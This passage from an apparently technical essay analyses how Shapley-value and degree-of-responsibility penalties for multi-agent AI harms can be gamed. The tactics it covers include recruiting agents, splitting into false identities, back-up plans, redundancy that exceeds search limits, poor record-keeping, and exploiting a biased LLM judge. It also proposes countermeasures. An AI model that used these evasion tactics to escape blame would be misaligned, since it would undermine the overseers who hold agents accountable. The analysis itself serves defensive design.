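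Shapley shares limit the gain from recruiting because they add up to the harm. The six original agents save a total of $300,000, and the five recruits pay that amount. Recruits that expected this charge would want compensation, which would use up the saving. The original agents therefore gain only if the recruits don't foresee the charge or can't pay it. Under the degree of responsibility, recruiting lowers total charges, so the original agents could compensate the recruits in full and still save $2.75 million.

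The effect also depends on what counts as proper behaviour. Suppose agent 1 recruited all five, and behaving properly would have meant neither acting nor recruiting. Without agent 1 and its recruits, only five agents would have acted, so agent 1 could have prevented the harm alone and its degree of responsibility is 1. In the blame game, it is pivotal unless at least six others come before it, which gives it a share of 6/11, or $360,000. The other ten pay $30,000 each. Recruiting now more than triples agent 1's Shapley charge. To charge it this way, the evaluator needs a record of who recruited whom, and reruns showing that the recruits would not have acted without being recruited.

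### Splitting one agent into several

Suppose a harm requires both agents A and B. Whichever agent comes first in the order prevents the harm, so each has a Shapley share of 1/2. A's owner now replaces A with two copies, A1 and A2.

If either copy can cause the harm together with B, then preventing it takes either B alone or both copies. A copy is pivotal only when both copies come before B, which happens in two of the six possible orders (A1, A2, B and A2, A1, B). The copies' joint share is therefore 1/3, and B's rises to 2/3.

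If the harm requires both copies and B, any one of the three can prevent it, so the first agent in each order is pivotal. A copy comes first in four of the six orders, so the copies' joint share is 2/3.

More copies strengthen both effects. With $m$ copies, their joint share is $1/(m+1)$ if any one of them is enough and $m/(m+1)$ if all are needed. When any one is enough, splitting into five copies lowers the owner's charge from $330,000 to $110,000. An owner that could prevent the harm for $200,000 would do so before the split but not after it.

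Charging by degree of responsibility removes this particular gain if the owner pays for every copy. If either copy alone is enough to cause the harm, each has a degree of 1/2, so the two charges still add up to $660,000. If it takes both copies to cause the harm, each has a degree of 1 and the owner's bill doubles.

The owner has to know how the harm arises to choose the right split. If A or B could have caused the harm alone, the Shapley results are reversed. Two copies that can each cause it alone have a joint share of 2/3, and two that must act together have a joint share of 1/3.

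### Splits in weighted voting games

Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues (2014), in *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games*, studied how much a player's power changes when it divides its weight between false identities. The overdraft example is a game of this kind, with the refunds as weights. For a split into two in a game that starts with $n$ players, they prove that

$$\frac{2}{n+1}\,\phi \;\le\; \phi' + \phi'' \;\le\; \frac{2n}{n+1}\,\phi,$$

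where $\phi$ is the original Shapley share and $\phi'$ and $\phi''$ are the shares of the two identities.

The lower limit comes from counting orders. In any order where the original player is pivotal, replacing that player with the two identities side by side makes one of them pivotal, whichever comes first. Each such order therefore gives two new orders in which one of the identities is pivotal, while the total number of orders grows by a factor of $n+1$.

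For two players, the limits are the 1/3 and 2/3 found above. For the harm that happens only if all six agents skip a check, a split could change one agent's $110,000 charge to anything from $31,429 to $188,571. With 1,000 players, a split can't quite double a share, but it could reduce the share to about 1/500 of its original size.

Aziz and colleagues also show that deciding whether any split would raise a player's share is NP-hard, even if the player can split only into two equal halves. Rey and Rothe (2013), in *False-Name Manipulation in Weighted Voting Games is Hard for Probabilistic Polynomial Time*, strengthen this to hardness for PP, a class of questions about whether most of the possibilities pass a test. These theorems give a penalty scheme little protection, because they concern the hardest cases and because they are about raising a share, whereas an agent facing a penalty wants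 to lower it.

Lowering a share seems to be easy. Aziz and colleagues generated random games with 5 to 24 players and tried every way to split a player's weight into two whole numbers. Over 95.5% of the games had at least one split that raised the player's share. But most splits lowered it, and in most settings more than 70% did. They call these splits harmful because the players in their games want power, but an owner trying to reduce its blame could often succeed by splitting an agent at random.

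Research on rewards can therefore give false reassurance about blame. *Pool Formation in Oceanic Games* (2025) studies a few large players among a mass of tiny ones, and proves that no large player gains by splitting at the equilibria it considers when the Shapley value divides the rewards. This means splitting can't raise a player's total share there, but a penalised agent would split to lower it. *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (2021) allows several large players to split at once, and proves that their combined Shapley share can't exceed twice their proportion of the total weight. Blame depends on the lower limit instead, and the paper's lower limit is only a conjecture supported by experiments.

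### Values designed to resist copying

Much of the work on copying concerns markets for training data, where a seller can duplicate a dataset at almost no cost. In an example from *A Marketplace for Data* (2018), two sellers offer the same information and each gets half the payment. If one sells a second copy, its Shapley share rises to 2/3, although the buyer's model is no more accurate. The seller has inflated its credit by copying, contrary to the claim in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* that dividing rewards by Shapley value prevents credit inflation and free-riding.

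Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, analyse games in which a player adds less to larger groups and a copy adds nothing to a group that already contains another copy. They prove that a player's total Shapley value never falls when it makes one copy of itself. Its total under the Banzhaf value, which weights all groups equally, stays the same with one extra copy and does not rise with more. This follows from 2-efficiency, the property that two players' values add up to the value of the single player they would form by merging.

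In the harm that needs A and B, A's owner would pay the following amounts:

| Identities A uses | Shapley, any one is enough | Shapley, all must act | Banzhaf, either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $330,000 | $330,000 | $330,000 |
| 2 | $220,000 | $440,000 | $330,000 |
| 5 | $110,000 | $550,000 | $103,125 |

Under the Banzhaf value, an owner gains nothing by using two identities, but an owner who uses five pays less than a third of the original charge. Han and colleagues count the value as robust because their definition requires only that copying never raises the total, whereas a penalty scheme also needs copying not to lower it.

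Another option is to change how a group's value is measured when computing blame shares. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) replaces model accuracy with a different measure of what a group of sellers is worth. In its test, one seller made four replicas of its data. The replicating seller's combined share rose and the honest seller's fell when accuracy was the measure, but the two stayed equal under the new one. A similar change for blame would have to keep a group's value tied to the harm it could have prevented, or the shares would no longer measure blame.

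### Back-up plans

An agent can also reduce its responsibility through its own later actions. Triantafyllou and colleagues' 2022 paper on actual causation describes an assassin with two chances to poison a victim's water. He poisons it at the first chance, but would have done so at the second if the water had still been clean. Saving the victim requires changing both decisions, so Chockler and Halpern's measure gives the assassin a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Without the back-up plan, it would be 1.

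Their remedy is to leave the agent's own contingency actions out of the count. For a given cause and contingency, an agent's score is

$$\frac{m}{|A|+|W|-w},$$

where $|A|$ and $|W|$ are the numbers of actions in the cause and the contingency, $m$ is the number of the agent's own actions in the cause, and $w$ is the number in the contingency. The assassin has one action in each, so he scores 1/(1+1−1) = 1 with or without the back-up plan. The agent's degree is a weighted average of its scores over all causes and contingencies.

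The correction doesn't stop an agent from diluting its share by recruiting others, because other agents' actions still count. When all eleven agents act and six are enough to cause the harm, there are 462 sets of six whose restraint would prevent it. Each agent belongs to 252 of these sets and scores 1/6 in each. With equal weights, its degree is 1/11, compared with 1/6 when only six act. Both values equal the Shapley shares.

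Splitting can also defeat the correction. If a second identity carries out the back-up plan, the contingency action counts as another agent's. The first identity scores 1/2 and the second scores 0, so the owner again halves its responsibility. The method works only if the evaluator knows which identities have the same owner.

The method also requires much more computation than finding one smallest contingency, because it averages over all of them. Triantafyllou and colleagues found 19 combinations of cause, replacement actions and contingency in a single five-round card game. They used exhaustive search, considered at most four changed actions at a time, and assumed that the evaluator knows every agent's policy and all the random influences. A harm that any 500 of 1,000 agents could cause has about 2.7 × 10^299 minimal sets. The authority also has to choose the weights. In the card game,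 taking more information into account moved most of the responsibility from one player to the other.

### Lowering the estimate

Redundant steps can lower an estimate by more than they lower the true degree. When all eleven agents act, each owes $110,000 but is charged nothing if the search is limited to four changes. An owner that knew the limit could deliberately add enough redundancy to exceed it.

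Missing logs make it harder to identify the responsible agent. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the judge was about 12 percentage points less likely to name the right agent when it saw only the agents' outputs. For a $660,000 penalty, that lowers the responsible agent's expected charge by about $79,000.

Cautious estimates increase the reward for keeping poor records. In the example of two payment queues, a wide margin for error cut agent B's Blackstone-consistent charge from the correct $165,000 to $33,000, so B would save $132,000 by keeping a poor record. The rule that protects careful agents from overpaying would then also lower the charge for agents that hide evidence.

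A known sampling rule lets agents predict their charges. If the authority published its 1,000 sampled orders in advance, agents that are never pivotal in them would know that skipping the safety check added nothing to their expected penalty, as long as the others skipped it too. The estimates would still be unbiased for anyone who didn't know the orders.

Judges based on language models can be predictable even without a published rule. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) tested models that passed work along a chain and had to identify where a defect had entered. For omissions, GPT-4.1 Mini blamed the first link in 95% of episodes, wherever the omission occurred. If an authority relied on this judge, later agents would rarely be penalized for their omissions, because the first agent would usually be blamed even if it had been careful.

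The most direct evidence of deliberate manipulation comes from research on explaining predictions. KernelSHAP and related methods measure a feature's importance by comparing predictions with those for a background sample. Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, left the prediction model unchanged but biased the choice of that sample. This reduced the measured importance of a sensitive feature by up to 90% without being detected.

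A blame evaluator makes a similar comparison when it replaces an agent's actions with proper behaviour. An owner that supplied the replacement actions could choose ones almost as harmful as the originals, and its agent would then seem to have made little difference. The authority should therefore choose the replacements itself.

### Countermeasures

If the evaluator treats A's copies as one player, A's owner again has a 1/2 share of the harm that needs both A and B, however many copies it runs. Grouping can also make surplus copies costly. Suppose one of the six agents in the recruiting example adds five copies of itself. If the original and its copies count as separate players, they pay $360,000 in total. If they count as one player, their owner pays the full $660,000, because it could have prevented the harm alone and the other five agents together could not.

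*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) tests this idea on payments for data. It groups identities using evidence of where their data came from, such as similarity between datasets. An attacker keeps some of the gain from false names if the grouping misses a link between two copies, and honest providers' payments are distorted if it groups independent providers by mistake. When the attacker used near-duplicates, a strict enough similarity threshold worked as well as perfect knowledge of who owned what. When the attacker divided its data between identities instead, no threshold helped. At one setting, the measured gain from cheating was 1.84 with grouping and 1.60 with ordinary Shapley values without grouping. The tests covered attempts to raise a payment, so they don't show how well grouping would stop owners from lowering a penalty.

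Ownership may also be hard to establish. *AgentValve* (2026) notes that ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents in open markets, lists false identities as a security risk. The paper's own approach caps the total that clients can lose to dishonest providers, which limits the damage but doesn't identify whom an authority should charge.

The random seed is the number from which a computer generates its random orders. If the authority draws the seed after the incident, no agent can know its sampled positions when it decides how careful to be. The authority can instead choose the seed in advance, publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it, and reveal the seed after the incident. Anyone can then check the calculation and confirm that the authority didn't pick the seed afterwards to favour someone. Keeping the seed secret restores the premise that agents can't foresee sampling error, but it doesn't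 correct errors caused by a search limit or by a judge that always blames the first link.

**Penalising missing records.** When an owner is responsible for a gap in the record, an authority could charge it the highest share consistent with the remaining record. In the payment example, B would then pay its full $165,000 and save nothing by keeping a poor record. A fixed penalty would also work if the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection exceeded the $132,000 saved.

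But the highest-share rule overcharges owners who lose records by accident, and it gives rivals a reason to delete an owner's records. The authority can reduce both problems by storing logs where agents can't alter them. It could then keep using the lowest plausible share for gaps in the records that the owner didn't cause.
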